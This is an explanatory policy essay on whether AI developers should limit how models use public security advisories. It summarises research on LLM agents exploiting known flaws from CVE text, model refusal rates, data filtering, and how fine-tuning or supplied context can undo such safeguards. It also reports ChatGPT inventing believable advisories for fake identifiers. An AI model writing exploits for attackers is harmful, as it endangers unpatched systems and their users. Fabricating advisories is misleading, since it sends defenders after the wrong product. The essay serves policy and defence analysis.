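# Should frontier AI developers restrict how their models use security advisories?

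## What a security advisory is and how a language model uses one

A security advisory is a public notice that describes a flaw in software, the versions that contain it and the fix. Software companies, open-source projects and public bodies issue many advisories so that people who run the software can repair it. Because an advisory has to explain the flaw, it also gives attackers a starting point against systems where the fix has not yet been installed.

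Advisories have always been useful to both defenders and attackers. Language models have made this more pressing because a model working as an agent, using tools such as a terminal or a browser over many steps, can check a company's systems against an advisory. It can also try to write an exploit, which is code or a sequence of actions that uses the flaw to make a system do what its owner does not want. This raises the question of whether frontier developers, the companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that build the most capable models, should limit how their models use advisories.

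### The life of a flaw

A fictional example shows the usual order of events. A researcher notices that Ferrywren, an open-source library that other programs use to read calendar files, mishandles some files and can expose another user's data. The flaw is a zero-day because nobody who could fix it knows about it. The researcher writes privately to the maintainers, and they agree on an embargo, a period in which both sides keep the flaw secret while the maintainers prepare a fix. The CVE Program, which runs the public Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures catalogue, lists an embargo among the common elements of a disclosure policy in its *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026). The programme requires no particular policy, so the people involved decide how long an embargo lasts, and embargoes sometimes fail.

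The flaw often gets its identifier during the embargo, when a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA), an organisation authorised by the programme, reserves a number for it. A vendor that is itself a CNA normally has the first chance to do so. For vendors outside the scheme, MITRE, the US non-profit that serves as the programme's secretariat, has a CNA of last resort. According to MITRE, discoverers sometimes get an identifier there and pass it to the vendor before they make the flaw public.

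The Ferrywren maintainers then release version 4.2.1, which contains the patch, and publish an advisory the same day urging users to upgrade. A CVE record, the catalogue's entry for the flaw, should follow within 24 hours of disclosure and must follow within 72. The record must link to at least one other public source published no later than the record itself, which is why the advisory usually comes first. Some advisories come out before a fix exists, because the CVE Program tells its members to assign identifiers whether or not a flaw has been fixed.

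Ferrywren's flaw becomes an n-day when 4.2.1 is released, meaning that it has been disclosed but is still open on every system whose owner has not installed the update. The patch gap is the time between a fix's release and its installation on a given system, and it can last from an hour to years depending on the firm. Attackers can exploit a flaw within hours. Tony Camp, head of product at the security vendor Manifest, gives an example in *Advisories Are Now Exploit Specs. Act Accordingly*, published in Manufacturing Business Technology. A flaw in Marimo, a Python notebook tool, became public on 8 April 2026, and the security firm Sysdig dated the first attack to nine hours and 41 minutes later. There was no public proof of concept, a minimal exploit written to show that a flaw is real, so Camp concludes that someone built the exploit from the advisory text. That is plausible, though the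 repaired code of open-source software is often public by then, and an attacker can learn from that too.

### Who publishes advisories, and what is in them

The vendor or the project usually publishes first, and others then copy, correct and add to what it wrote. The common index is the CVE catalogue, which had more than 337,000 records in March 2026 and was gaining about 248 a day, according to *CVE-Conditioned Exploit Generation with LLMs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026). The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) lists every CVE. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs the NVD, used to aim to add a severity score and a list of affected products to each record. After submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025, NIST (2026) announced that from 15 April it would add these details only to flaws that meet its priority criteria. The others still appear, labelled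 "lowest priority". Security teams therefore now get less guidance on the urgency of many new records, and they might use a language model to sort them.

GitHub, the code-hosting site, runs an Advisory Database that draws on the NVD, reports that projects file on GitHub, and lists kept by programming communities such as Python, Go and Rust. GitHub staff check some entries and match them to software packages, but other entries come from the NVD unreviewed.

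Frontier developers may start publishing security advisories. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* would let AI companies whose models find flaws assign identifiers and publish records for an initial six months. Humans must validate the findings, and the company must notify the vendor before publishing. The programme also recommends that these companies use their models to propose fixes and describe safeguards for people who cannot upgrade immediately. A developer in the pilot would therefore write advisories and run its models on the same material, which is hard to reconcile with a blanket rule against models handling it.

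A CVE record must name at least one product, give the type or cause of the flaw, and contain a prose description and a public reference. It should also name the fixed versions. GitHub's entries add a severity level from low to critical and sometimes a workaround. Many also carry an EPSS score, an estimate of the probability that someone will exploit the flaw in the next 30 days. An exploit is not among the standard fields, though the references may lead to one. The advisory for the fictional library might look like this:

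| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | CVE-1900-0417 |
| Package | ferrywren |
| Summary | Ferrywren does not properly check some calendar files. A remote user could read data belonging to other users. |
| Type of flaw | Improper input validation |
| Severity | High |
| Affected versions | All versions before 4.2.1 |
| Fixed version | 4.2.1 |
| Workaround | Turn off calendar import until the upgrade |
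| Reference | Ferrywren 4.2.1 release notes |

The CVE Program reserves numbers that begin with CVE-1900 for examples, so nobody can mistake this entry for a real one.

### Why the text is open

GitHub publishes each advisory as a file in the Open Source Vulnerability format, which has fixed, labelled fields that a program can parse. Dependabot, GitHub's alert service, can therefore compare the packages a project uses with the affected versions in the database and warn the owner without anyone reading the advisory first. This works only if the data can be shared. When GitHub opened the database to outside contributors in 2022, it argued that free and open security data was critical to securing the software supply chain. The CVE Program requires a vendor that is a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) to publish its vulnerability information where anyone can read it, without a login or terms that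 restrict general-purpose use, though the vendor may put additional information behind tighter terms.

GitHub (2026) licenses its advisory database under Creative Commons Attribution 4.0 (CC BY 4.0), which lets anyone copy, adapt and reuse the material, including commercially, if they credit the source, for which a link is enough. People who contribute corrections give up their rights in them under the Creative Commons Zero licence. The CVE Program's *Terms of Use* grant a free and irrevocable licence to reproduce the catalogue and make derivative works, provided that copies include MITRE's copyright notice and the licence itself. Terms can differ within a single record because several organisations may write parts of it. For example, the Erlang Ecosystem Foundation's numbering authority (EEF CNA) licenses its own parts under CC BY 4.0 and leaves the rest under their authors' terms.

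None of these terms applies specifically to language models. In a study of models that write exploits, Chen and colleagues cite GitHub's CC BY 4.0 licence for the advisories they used. The publishers have already given permission, so any limit on training with advisory text would have to come from the developers or a government.

### Where advisory text reaches a model

A model first learns from advisories in pretraining, when it learns to predict text from an enormous collection, much of it gathered from the web. In *Using LLMs for Security Advisory Investigations*, Abdullah, Nugroho and colleagues (2025) gave ChatGPT the identifiers of 100 real CVEs and asked it for the details. A single evaluator judged 96 of the answers believable, yet 95 were totally different from the original advisories. For 100 made-up identifiers, ChatGPT produced 97 believable advisories. It did far better when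 given the text of real advisories and asked for the identifiers, getting 94 of 100 right. The model seems to have learned something from this kind of text without being able to recite particular entries. Pretraining also ends at a cut-off date, so it cannot include advisories published later, and the newest advisories are the ones that the fewest system owners have acted on.

Later training can use flaws as exercises. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, and training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. Known flaws suit this because the fix provides a way to check each attempt. CyberGym, a benchmark of 1,507 real flaws from 188 software projects, counts an attempt as a success if the model's input crashes the old version of the program but not the repaired one. Researchers designed CyberGym as a test, but *Mastermind* (2026) uses it for training feedback, with partial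 credit for intermediate milestones. *CVE-Factory* (2026) is an effort to turn security flaws into agent tasks at scale. In such tasks the model learns from the flaw itself, even if it never sees the advisory text, so a filter that looked only for that text could miss these tasks.

More people can do fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller and more specialised set of data. The original developer of an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, cannot control how others fine-tune it. Chen and colleagues paired vulnerability descriptions with published proofs of concept and used the pairs to fine-tune an open-weight model of eight billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The quality of its draft exploits improved by more than 42.5%. Another language model graded the drafts on eight criteria, so the figure reflects that model's ratings and not how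 many attacks worked.

The other way an advisory can reach a model is through its context, the text the model receives or fetches while it works. For example, a user can paste an advisory into a chat. The same researchers tested 17 models with six levels of context, from the bare CVE description to a bundle that included NVD data, GitHub advisories and related files. In the best-known experiment on how much this text matters, Fang and colleagues reported in 2024 that an agent exploited 87% of a small set of known flaws with the CVE description and 7% without it.

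An agent can also look up advisories itself and use them as their publishers intended, to find and fix vulnerable packages. GitHub (2026) offers a tool for this, in public preview since May, that works through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to outside services. When a programmer asks the agent to check a project, the agent sends the list of packages to the Advisory Database, which returns the affected packages, the severity of each flaw and the versions to upgrade to.

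A rule at any one of these points does not cover the others. Data filtering, which removes chosen material before training, is the clearest example. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), which dealt with hazardous knowledge in biology, found that models pretrained on filtered data were more than ten times as resistant to tampering as models that developers had made safe afterwards. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) accordingly counts filtering among the strongest protections for open-weight models. It adds that filtering limits what a model knows but does not prevent the model from using dangerous information that someone supplies later. This is a major limitation for advisories, because they are public by design.

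A chat service that blocks pasted advisories doesn't remove whatever skill the model gained in training. A ban on fetching advisories would disable GitHub's dependency check along with an attacker's research. Developers can enforce rules on use only where they run the model, so these rules do little once the weights are public. Closing every route would require a rule for each one, and each rule would hinder defenders in some way.

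### What defenders and attackers do with it

Suppose a hospital's security team receives the Ferrywren advisory. The team first checks whether any of its programs include a version before 4.2.1. Camp argues that organisations lose more time on this step than on patching because their software inventories are incomplete. Next the team ranks the flaw against everything else that came in that day, using the severity level, the EPSS score if there is one, and whether outsiders can reach the affected system. If the upgrade has to wait, someone writes a detection rule, a pattern that monitoring software uses to flag attempts to exploit the flaw. Finally, the team tests the patch to check that it fixes the flaw and breaks nothing else.

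An attacker starts from the same notice. They look for systems still running an old version of Ferrywren, find the fault using the description and the changes in 4.2.1, write an exploit, and use it before the owners upgrade.

Attackers and defenders do much of the same work with an advisory. Writing a good detection rule requires knowing what an attack looks like, and the surest way to test a patch is to run a working exploit against a copy of the old version and then against the new one. A model that receives the advisory and a request for a proof of concept may therefore be unable to tell whether it is helping an attacker or a defender. Other steps are easier to tell apart. An attacker gains nothing from upgrading a package, and a hospital protecting its own systems has no need to scan strangers' systems for old versions.

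### What a restriction could limit

A developer could restrict the text a model uses, the tasks it performs or the people who use it. Restricting the text means keeping advisories out of training data or stopping a deployed model from reading them. In the hospital's case, a ban on reading advisories would block both the version check and the exploit.

Under a limit on the task, the model can read the Ferrywren advisory, explain it and find the affected programs, but must refuse to write the exploit. Models already refuse such requests, at very different rates. In early tests by Chen and colleagues, which used single requests for exploits, OpenAI's o3 refused about 40% of the time and GPT-5 more than 82%. The later GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 refused less than 10% of the time, with slightly different prompts. Chen and colleagues caution that these rates do not carry over to agents.

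A limit on the user, usually called trusted access, lets verified people get help that the model refuses to others. OpenAI did this in April 2026 with GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its model fine-tuned for security work. Only members of the company's Trusted Access for Cyber Defense programme could use it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026).

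Developers can combine these limits, for instance by refusing exploit requests from the general public but accepting them from a verified hospital team. The question is which limits, if any, a developer should apply to a notice like Ferrywren's, and whether to apply them in training, in use or both. No frontier developer is known to have published a rule specifically about advisory text. Developers' policies cover cyber data or exploit requests in general, so most arguments for or against restricting advisories have to be drawn from debates about those broader categories.

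## The case for restricting advisory text in training and deployment

The case for restricting advisories rests on four claims: attackers and defenders read the same text, an agent lets either side act on it quickly and cheaply, publishers cannot control who reads it, and developers can control what a model learns from it and does with it. If these claims are all right, only a developer can both help the hospital install Ferrywren 4.2.1 and refuse to help an attacker break in before then.

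### How well each claim holds

Attackers and defenders read the same text but may not gain equally from it. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) offers a framework for judging which side a publication helps more. The gain to attackers depends on whether they would have obtained the knowledge anyway and whether they can apply it. The gain to defenders also depends on whether an effective fix exists and how hard it is to spread. Shevlane and Dafoe conclude that disclosing software flaws often favours defence, at least after the vendor has had time to prepare a patch. Vendors can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it. Attackers might well have found the flaw themselves.

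A supporter of restriction can accept this and reply that, since 2020, agents have sped up attackers more than defenders. Shevlane and Dafoe reason that publication most helps attackers who are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. That group was fairly small when turning an advisory into an exploit took a trained specialist, but it grows if an agent can do the specialist's part. Agents can also help vendors write patches, but a hospital that can take its systems offline only on Sunday nights still has to wait until then to install them.

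*LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024), which compared an agent's success with and without the CVE description, provides evidence that agents make attacks cheap. The agent consisted of GPT-4, ordinary tools such as a browser and a terminal, and 91 lines of code. An average attempt cost $3.52 and 40% of attempts succeeded, so a working exploit cost about $8.80. The paper estimates that a human expert would cost $25, assuming half an hour's work at $50 an hour, and presents these figures only as a rough guide to the trend.

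The low price of a single attempt may matter more than the comparison with a human. With about 248 new CVE records a day, an attacker could have had an agent try each of them once for less than $900 a day. Most of those attempts would have failed, because many CVE records concern closed software or describe the flaw too vaguely, whereas Fang and colleagues picked flaws in open-source software that they could reproduce. But at that price, an attacker could afford many failures.

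The same experiment suggests that a restriction would have to cover the advisories a model reads during deployment. Eleven of the 15 flaws became public after GPT-4's training data ended, and the agent exploited nine of those eleven. GPT-4 could not have learned about these flaws in pretraining, so the specific help came from the descriptions the agent read while it worked. Keeping advisories out of pretraining would not have prevented those nine attacks, unless it had made the model worse at security work in general.

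Publishers can't choose who reads an advisory once it is out, since the CVE Program's rules require open publication. Before that, they have more control than the argument allows, because they can use an embargo to choose readers and a vendor decides how much detail to put in its notice. Someone worried about what agents do with advisories could therefore ask publishers to change the text instead of asking developers to change the models.

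Developers have the most control over models they run themselves, but even there their tools are imperfect. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes methods for removing abilities from a model as still largely experimental for cyber risks. It adds that training a model to refuse changes its behaviour without removing the underlying ability.

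Whether the argument succeeds depends on several questions of fact, which later sections take up:

- how much an advisory adds to what a current model can do
- whether removing data from training removes the skill
- whether checks on users can keep attackers out
- which side gains more time after publication
- what one developer's rule is worth if attackers can use another company's model

When researchers excuse a risky publication by saying that others would soon publish the same thing, Shevlane and Dafoe advise them to ask which decision they would want the whole field to make. A supporter of restriction could put the same question to developers, although the answer has less force if some developers are certain to ignore it.

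A model that refuses to write exploits protects organisations that patch late, but it also makes work harder for others, including organisations that test their patches carefully. Someone has to decide how much of that difficulty to accept for the sake of the protection, and no experiment will settle this because it is a question of values.

### Who holds which part of the view

Fang and colleagues supply most of the evidence for restricting advisory text, but they do not propose keeping advisories away from models. They write instead that their findings "raise questions around the widespread deployment of highly capable LLM agents". They did restrict their own work, leaving the agent's instructions out of the public paper and offering them on request.

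Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, has gone further in practice. When it announced its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it said it aimed not to release "open weights that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", The Indian Express reported. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Maier's (2026) summary of the announcement, Moonshot had traced the model's growing skill at exploiting flaws to security material in the general data used for mid-training, a stage between pretraining and the final training, and to security tasks in reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

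Moonshot tested the effect of the cuts using recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, giving the agent the source code and a short hint. This is close to the n-day case that matters for advisories. The released model solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained without the cuts.

Moonshot justified releasing K3.1 Pro partly on the ground that it was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. By that relative standard, an open model could be released with any level of skill at exploiting advisories, as long as a closed model had reached that level first. Moonshot also argued that open weights help defenders, for example by letting organisations check old code that rarely gets a security review. It therefore agrees that developers should control what their models learn, but not that the public should never have the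 resulting skill. Moonshot also did not redo the pretraining. *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a post-trained version of the earlier Kimi K3, so whatever K3 had learned from advisories in pretraining presumably remained.

### What the Frontier Model Forum's thresholds cover

The largest Western developers have made a more general commitment. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, the members of the industry-supported non-profit Frontier Model Forum, have each published a framework for severe risks. Each framework includes cyber thresholds, which are levels of ability, set in advance, at which the company will test a model more closely or add safeguards.

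According to the Frontier Model Forum, most of these thresholds share two ideas. The first is uplift for non-experts, meaning help that lets people with little security training carry out sophisticated attacks. The second is autonomy, meaning the model conducts a whole attack without a person directing it.

The details differ, but most of the firms mention zero-days or new flaws:

- Amazon's threshold is a model that would help a moderately skilled person discover new, high-value flaws and automate their exploitation.
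- Anthropic's is the ability to significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive attacks, with the discovery of new zero-day exploit chains as one example.
- Google's is uplift in high-impact attacks that adds expected harm at severe scale. It does not mention zero-days.
- Meta has one level for breaking into a well-protected corporate network from start to finish, another for finding and exploiting critical zero-days before defenders can patch them, and a third for fraud.
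- Microsoft's "high" level is meaningful help with highly disruptive attacks, for example through new zero-day chains. Its "critical" level includes helping a low-skilled person identify and exploit major flaws.
- OpenAI's "high" level includes automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in real operations. Its "critical" level is a model that can build working zero-day exploits for many hardened systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general goal.

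The Forum says it emphasizes zero-days because finding new weaknesses independently requires a jump in ability over exploiting known ones. Meta's wording suggests another reason, which is that defenders cannot patch a flaw they don't know about, whereas an n-day usually has a fix the owner could have installed. These frameworks are also meant for extreme harms. A draft Chinese export rule that The Indian Express described in October 2026 has a similar emphasis. It would restrict AI tools that help discover flaws and ban exports of AI technology that generates malware.

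The thresholds cover known flaws only indirectly. Meta's threshold describes a fully patched corporate network, where an attack using a flaw like Ferrywren's would fail. Amazon counts only help that goes beyond publicly available research and tools. An advisory is public, but a model that turned it into a working attack would still be adding something. Google's threshold and Microsoft's critical level could more easily cover known flaws. If a model helped unskilled criminals use n-days against thousands of hospitals, the harm could plausibly be severe enough to count.

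A threshold based on zero-days brings in safeguards at about the point where access to advisory text starts to matter less. The GPT-4 agent that Fang and colleagues tested was nowhere near finding zero-days in hardened systems, yet it exploited most of the flaws when given their CVE descriptions and failed at most of them without. A model that can find flaws itself needs advisories less, although they still save it time. A developer that wanted to limit n-day attacks would need a lower threshold or a separate rule.

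Safeguards triggered by a zero-day threshold can also cover n-days. In August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that its model Astra had reached the critical level. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) lists the controls that followed, among them isolated test environments and restricted access to networks and tools. These controls apply to all of the model's work, including work on known flaws. *OpenAI's Astra Crosses 'Critical' Cyber Threshold After Finding Zero-Days* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that by September OpenAI had decided Astra had reached that level. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI has also been rewriting its framework, so its thresholds may no longer match the wording the Forum published in February.

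### Six rules a developer could adopt

A developer that accepted the argument would still have to choose among at least six possible rules, and the Ferrywren advisory shows how much they differ.

The developer could leave advisories out of pretraining by dropping CVE records, GitHub's advisories and pages that repeat them. This would have no direct effect on the Ferrywren notice, because any model already in use finished pretraining before the notice existed. The hospital and the attacker can both give the model the text. A model that has read few descriptions of flaws may be worse at understanding a new one, but that would affect both of them.

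Leaving out training tasks built from known flaws would more directly limit the skill attackers want. In these tasks the model practises triggering real flaws, which should help it write an exploit for Ferrywren but also check that version 4.2.1 fixes the problem.

Under a refusal rule, the model helps the hospital with everything except writing the exploit, so the hospital loses the surest test of its patch. The Frontier Model Forum gives a similar example of safety training, in which a model explains defensive ideas but refuses step-by-step help with exploits. Detection rules are a borderline case, because a precise description of a malicious calendar file gets someone partway to making one.

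A waiting period would lift that refusal after a fixed time, say 30 days, on the reasoning that most of the danger lies in the period when few owners have patched. It should start when the fix comes out, since some advisories appear before a fix exists. No single length suits everyone, because attackers reached Marimo within hours, while some owners take years to update. A longer wait protects more of the slow owners but does more harm to defenders who want to test the patch on the first day. The waiting period should not apply to the whole text, because the hospital would then lose help with the version check when it is most urgent.

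Limits on fetching would stop an agent from looking up advisories for itself. People could still paste one in, so the limits would do little against an attacker who cares only about Ferrywren. They would do more against someone who wants to try every new CVE record each day, but they would also hinder the hospital, which may have thousands of packages to check. A narrower rule might let the agent fetch the package name, the affected versions and the fix but not the prose description. The labelled fields in GitHub's advisories should make that feasible. The hospital could then run its check, but an attacker would still learn which versions to look for.

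Finally, the developer could offer exploit help only to verified users, as OpenAI's trusted access programme does for security work. The hospital's team could then test its patch on the first day. This approach depends on how well the developer can tell that team from an attacker.

The table shows what each rule would allow, assuming that the model would otherwise help with every task and that the waiting-period and verified-users rules cover only exploits.

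| Rule | Defence: find and upgrade affected programs | Defence: write a detection rule | Defence: test the patch with an exploit | Attack: write an exploit to use on others | Attack: search for strangers' unpatched systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave advisories out of pretraining | Yes | Yes, perhaps less well | Yes, perhaps less well | Yes, perhaps less well | Yes |
| Leave out training tasks built from known flaws | Yes | Yes, perhaps less well | Yes, probably less well | Yes, probably less well | Yes |
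| Refuse to turn an advisory into an exploit | Yes | Mostly | No | No | Yes |
| Refuse for 30 days after the fix | Yes | Mostly | After 30 days | After 30 days | Yes |
| Stop agents fetching advisories | If the user supplies the text | If the user supplies the text | If the user supplies the text | If the user supplies the text | If the user supplies the versions |
| Write exploits for verified users only | Yes | Mostly, and fully for verified users | Verified users | Only if the attacker passes the check | Yes |

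Verification is the only rule that gives different answers to someone testing a patch and someone attacking a stranger. That is the main practical argument for verifying users, provided that the checks work. The last column shows that none of the six rules is aimed at searching the internet for systems that still run an old version of Ferrywren, which attackers need to do much more than defenders do. A developer could add a rule against scanning systems that the user cannot show they are entitled to test. This would barely affect the hospital, though firms that scan the internet to warn owners would want an exemption.

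### The comparison with biological weapons

The best-developed precedent for leaving text out of training comes from biology. For *Deep Ignorance*, researchers at EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some of them on filtered text. Their stricter filter dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a list related to biological threats, about 8% of the pretraining documents. The filtered models did much worse on questions about dangerous biology and no worse on general tests. They also resisted relearning the missing material during up to 10,000 steps of further training on it. A developer might hope to limit a model's knowledge of exploits in the same way.

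The researchers also ran a test that resembles the use of an advisory. They wrote 1,000 questions and gave the models a passage containing each answer, and the filtered models did well. Adding circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of chosen topics, prevented this, but no defence held when the researchers combined further training with the supplied passages. For biology, the hope is that an attacker won't have the right passage, but with Ferrywren the attacker always has it.

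The main difference between security advisories and pathogen research is how much publication helps defenders. Vendors write advisories for defence, and the advisories work only if a very large number of people read and act on them. Few people need a paper on making a virus spread more easily in order to protect themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe add that some viruses, such as HIV, have no vaccine, so publishing research about them may do little for defence. A software patch, by contrast, removes the flaw from every system that installs it. Withholding a pathogen paper from a model therefore harms defenders less than withholding an advisory.

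The protection would also be easier to undo. *Deep Ignorance* suggests that the scarcity of good training material may be a real obstacle to restoring the missing knowledge. Its biology material came from a collection of datasets and tests that also covers cybersecurity and chemistry and cost more than $200,000 to make in total. Anyone can download hundreds of thousands of CVE records for free, many with links to further technical detail.

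It is also unclear whether filtering can remove a model's ability to write exploits. *Deep Ignorance* suggests that filtering works for precise facts that appear in a small share of documents. Writing an exploit draws on general programming skill, which developers want their models to have. Moonshot's model kept most of its ability after the cuts, which fits this explanation, though Moonshot did not filter the original pretraining data.

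Advisories are more worrying than dangerous biological information in one respect. Someone with the biological knowledge still needs a laboratory, materials and practical skill to do harm, whereas someone with a working exploit needs only a computer and a target that has not installed the update. *Deep Ignorance* plays down the risk from models that can search the web, arguing that people could search it themselves. That argument is weaker for advisories, because an agent can read one and then write and run the attack.

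Some newer techniques might reduce how much filtering hinders defenders. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) acknowledges that dual-use material is hard to filter well, but describes filtering as the safer option while safeguards added after pretraining remain weak. It also reports that a developer could train the removed material back in fairly efficiently, though this would still be expensive for an adversary. Another method confines the sensitive knowledge to a small part of the model during training, so that the developer can remove that part. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) notes that this yields two models, and the one that keeps the sensitive knowledge could go only to trusted users.

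For advisories, such a split would make sense for the skill of writing exploits but much less sense for the text. *Deep Ignorance* suggests that a company could limit access to databases of sensitive biology to trusted users. No company could do that with the CVE catalogue, and the hospital's security team is better off because the catalogue is open to everyone.

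## The case against restricting it

Opponents of restriction first argue that it would hurt the people advisories are written for. Most of these people are busy, and many, like the hospital's security team, are short of staff. A language model could read an advisory and do part of the work for them. Opponents say a restriction would take away this help, while attackers could still read the same advisory.

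Tod Beardsley makes this case from the perspective of people who receive bug reports, in runZero's *LLMs are dual use, so use them* (2026). Beardsley sits on the CVE Board and used to run the vulnerability response section at CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. Vendors now receive a very large number of reports generated with AI tools, many of them duplicates because the tools keep finding the same flaws. Beardsley argues that vendors can no longer sort, check and fix these at human speed, so they should use models too. A model can compare a new report with earlier ones, draft a fix, and search the rest of the code for the same mistake. That search starts from a description of a known flaw, just as an attack based on an advisory does. Beardsley wrote for runZero, a security vendor that Dragos, another vendor, has since bought, but the advice would work with any capable model.

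In an abstract that Schneier (2026) reposted in *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI*, Melissa Hathaway, a former White House cybersecurity official, calls on governments and companies to repair flaws faster, coordinate patching on a large scale and invest steadily in tools that fix flaws automatically. Such tools need a description of the flaw to work from.

In SC Media's *The case for publishing proof-of-concept code in an AI world*, Douglas McKee defends publishing exploit code as well as descriptions of vulnerabilities. McKee directs vulnerability intelligence at Rapid7, which sells security products. McKee argues that security vendors can give a published proof of concept to a model and get detection rules, sometimes within seconds, so that defenders can recognise the attack before it reaches them. McKee offers no measurements, and the column itself reports that in December 2025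 attackers used a public proof of concept for a flaw called React2Shell to target more than 50 organisations within hours. McKee accepts that reckless disclosure does harm and asks for a middle ground. Defenders can get the benefit McKee describes only if models will read exploit code.

### How well models handle advisories

Abdullah and colleagues tested ChatGPT between April and June 2024. They drew the real CVE identifiers at random from GitHub's database and checked the invented ones against the NVD to make sure none existed. They asked ChatGPT to write advisories, to spot the invented identifiers, and to trace its own advisories back to the identifiers it had started from.

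| What ChatGPT received | What it had to produce | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 100 real identifiers | The advisory | 96 believable; 95 totally different from the original, 3 quite different, 2 somewhat different |
| 100 invented identifiers | The advisory | 97 believable |
| 100 invented identifiers | A judgement on whether each was real | None flagged as invented |
| The text of 100 real advisories | The identifier | 94 correct |
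| Its own advisories for the 100 real identifiers | The identifier it had started from | 1 correct |
| Its own advisories for the 100 invented identifiers | The identifier | 10 answers belonged to real flaws |

A security team that relied on this version of ChatGPT could have spent hours looking for the wrong product. The prompt may explain part of the failure, because it told ChatGPT to fill in labelled fields and return nothing else, which left no room to say that it did not recognise an identifier. But ChatGPT did no better when the researchers asked it directly whether the invented identifiers were real.

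These results are evidence against rules that stop deployed models from reading advisory text. ChatGPT did well only when it had the text, and a ban on fetching would move the hospital's model closer to the condition in which ChatGPT failed. A supporter of restriction could answer that developers should train models to answer "I don't know", or let them fetch only the labelled fields. Either would reduce the number of invented notices, but the fields alone would be little use for writing a detection rule.

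ChatGPT answered from memory in that test, whereas an agent connected to GitHub's Advisory Database can look up the record, so the 2024 error rates are a poor guide to how such an agent would perform. Beardsley warns that models are still prone to "hallucinations and wishful thinking" and tells bug hunters to check a finding before they report it. Newer models also have stricter safeguards, so a model may now refuse to help a defender with a task it is able to do.

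### The older dispute over full disclosure

Long before language models, security specialists argued about a similar question concerning full disclosure, which means releasing every detail of a flaw, sometimes including exploit code. Chris Wysopal, writing as Weld Pond, explained the practice in *Do security holes demand full disclosure?* after Marcus Ranum, who ran a security company, gave a keynote on the subject at the 2000 Black Hat conference.

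Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's security response centre, made the best case for secrecy. Culp (2001), in *It's Time to End Information Anarchy*, looked back on a year in which worms such as Code Red and Nimda had spread worldwide. Every worm on Culp's list used a flaw for which someone had already published step-by-step instructions, and some copied the published code down to the file names. Vendors had released patches up to a year earlier, so publicity had clearly not persuaded people to install them. Culp still wanted advisories, but only ones that named the product, the effect of the flaw and the fix. Culp wrote that administrators did not need to know how a flaw worked, just as someone taking an aspirin does not need to know how to cause a headache.

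Bruce Schneier, a cryptographer who had founded a security company, replied a month later in *Bug secrecy vs. full disclosure* (2001). Before researchers published details, he wrote, vendors left flaws unfixed for years and sometimes threatened the people who reported them. He argued that a vague notice let a vendor dismiss a flaw as theoretical, and that only demonstration code could show whether a patch worked. But he conceded that distributing easy-to-use exploits was irresponsible and possibly criminal, because people with no skill could use them.

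Security experts never settled whether publicizing vulnerabilities made software safer. In a pair of columns in January 2007, Schneier called full disclosure "a damned good idea" and the only reason vendors routinely patched, since insecure software costs customers far more than it costs the vendor. Ranum (2007), in *The Vulnerability Disclosure Game*, saw no improvement after a decade and accused researchers of using disclosure as free marketing. Eric Rescorla had already noted in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea* that there was no good data showing that embarrassment made vendors produce safer software.

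Agents undermine Culp's compromise, which relied on the difficulty of turning a notice that names a flaw into an exploit. In 2001 that took a skilled person. The GPT-4 agent that Fang and colleagues tested exploited most of the flaws in their study when given CVE descriptions, which are close to the kind of notice Culp considered safe. Agents also weaken the aspirin comparison, but in a way that favours openness. A hospital without an exploit specialist can now use details of how a flaw works, because an agent can turn them into a detection rule or a test of the patch.

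Schneier's concession is also more important now, because a public model that writes an exploit for anyone who pastes in an advisory is close to the easy-to-use tool he thought nobody should hand out. The argument that publicity forces vendors to act does not apply to restrictions on models, because vendors would still publish advisories if models could not read them.

### Attackers who already know

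McKee argues that capable attackers, especially those working for governments, will write their own exploit for any valuable flaw. If researchers keep their code private, only these attackers will have a working exploit, and defenders cannot test their controls or learn what an attack looks like. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security consultancy Luta Security, applies the same reasoning to models, arguing that bugs do not disappear when a model's guardrails make them harder to find.

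If models were restricted, however, the hospital could still read the Ferrywren notice and any published proof of concept, but it would lose the skilled labour that the model had supplied. The argument therefore holds for teams that cannot write an exploit themselves and have nobody to do it for them, which probably describes most hospitals. It is much weaker for a bank with its own specialists.

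Supporters of restriction can also ask which attackers McKee has in mind. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against judging a publication's risk by the most capable wrongdoers, since many others have less skill and fewer resources. McKee agrees that unskilled attackers run public code they do not understand. A model's refusal would not stop a government's hackers, but it could stop some unskilled attackers, depending on what other models they can get.

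### Writing secure code

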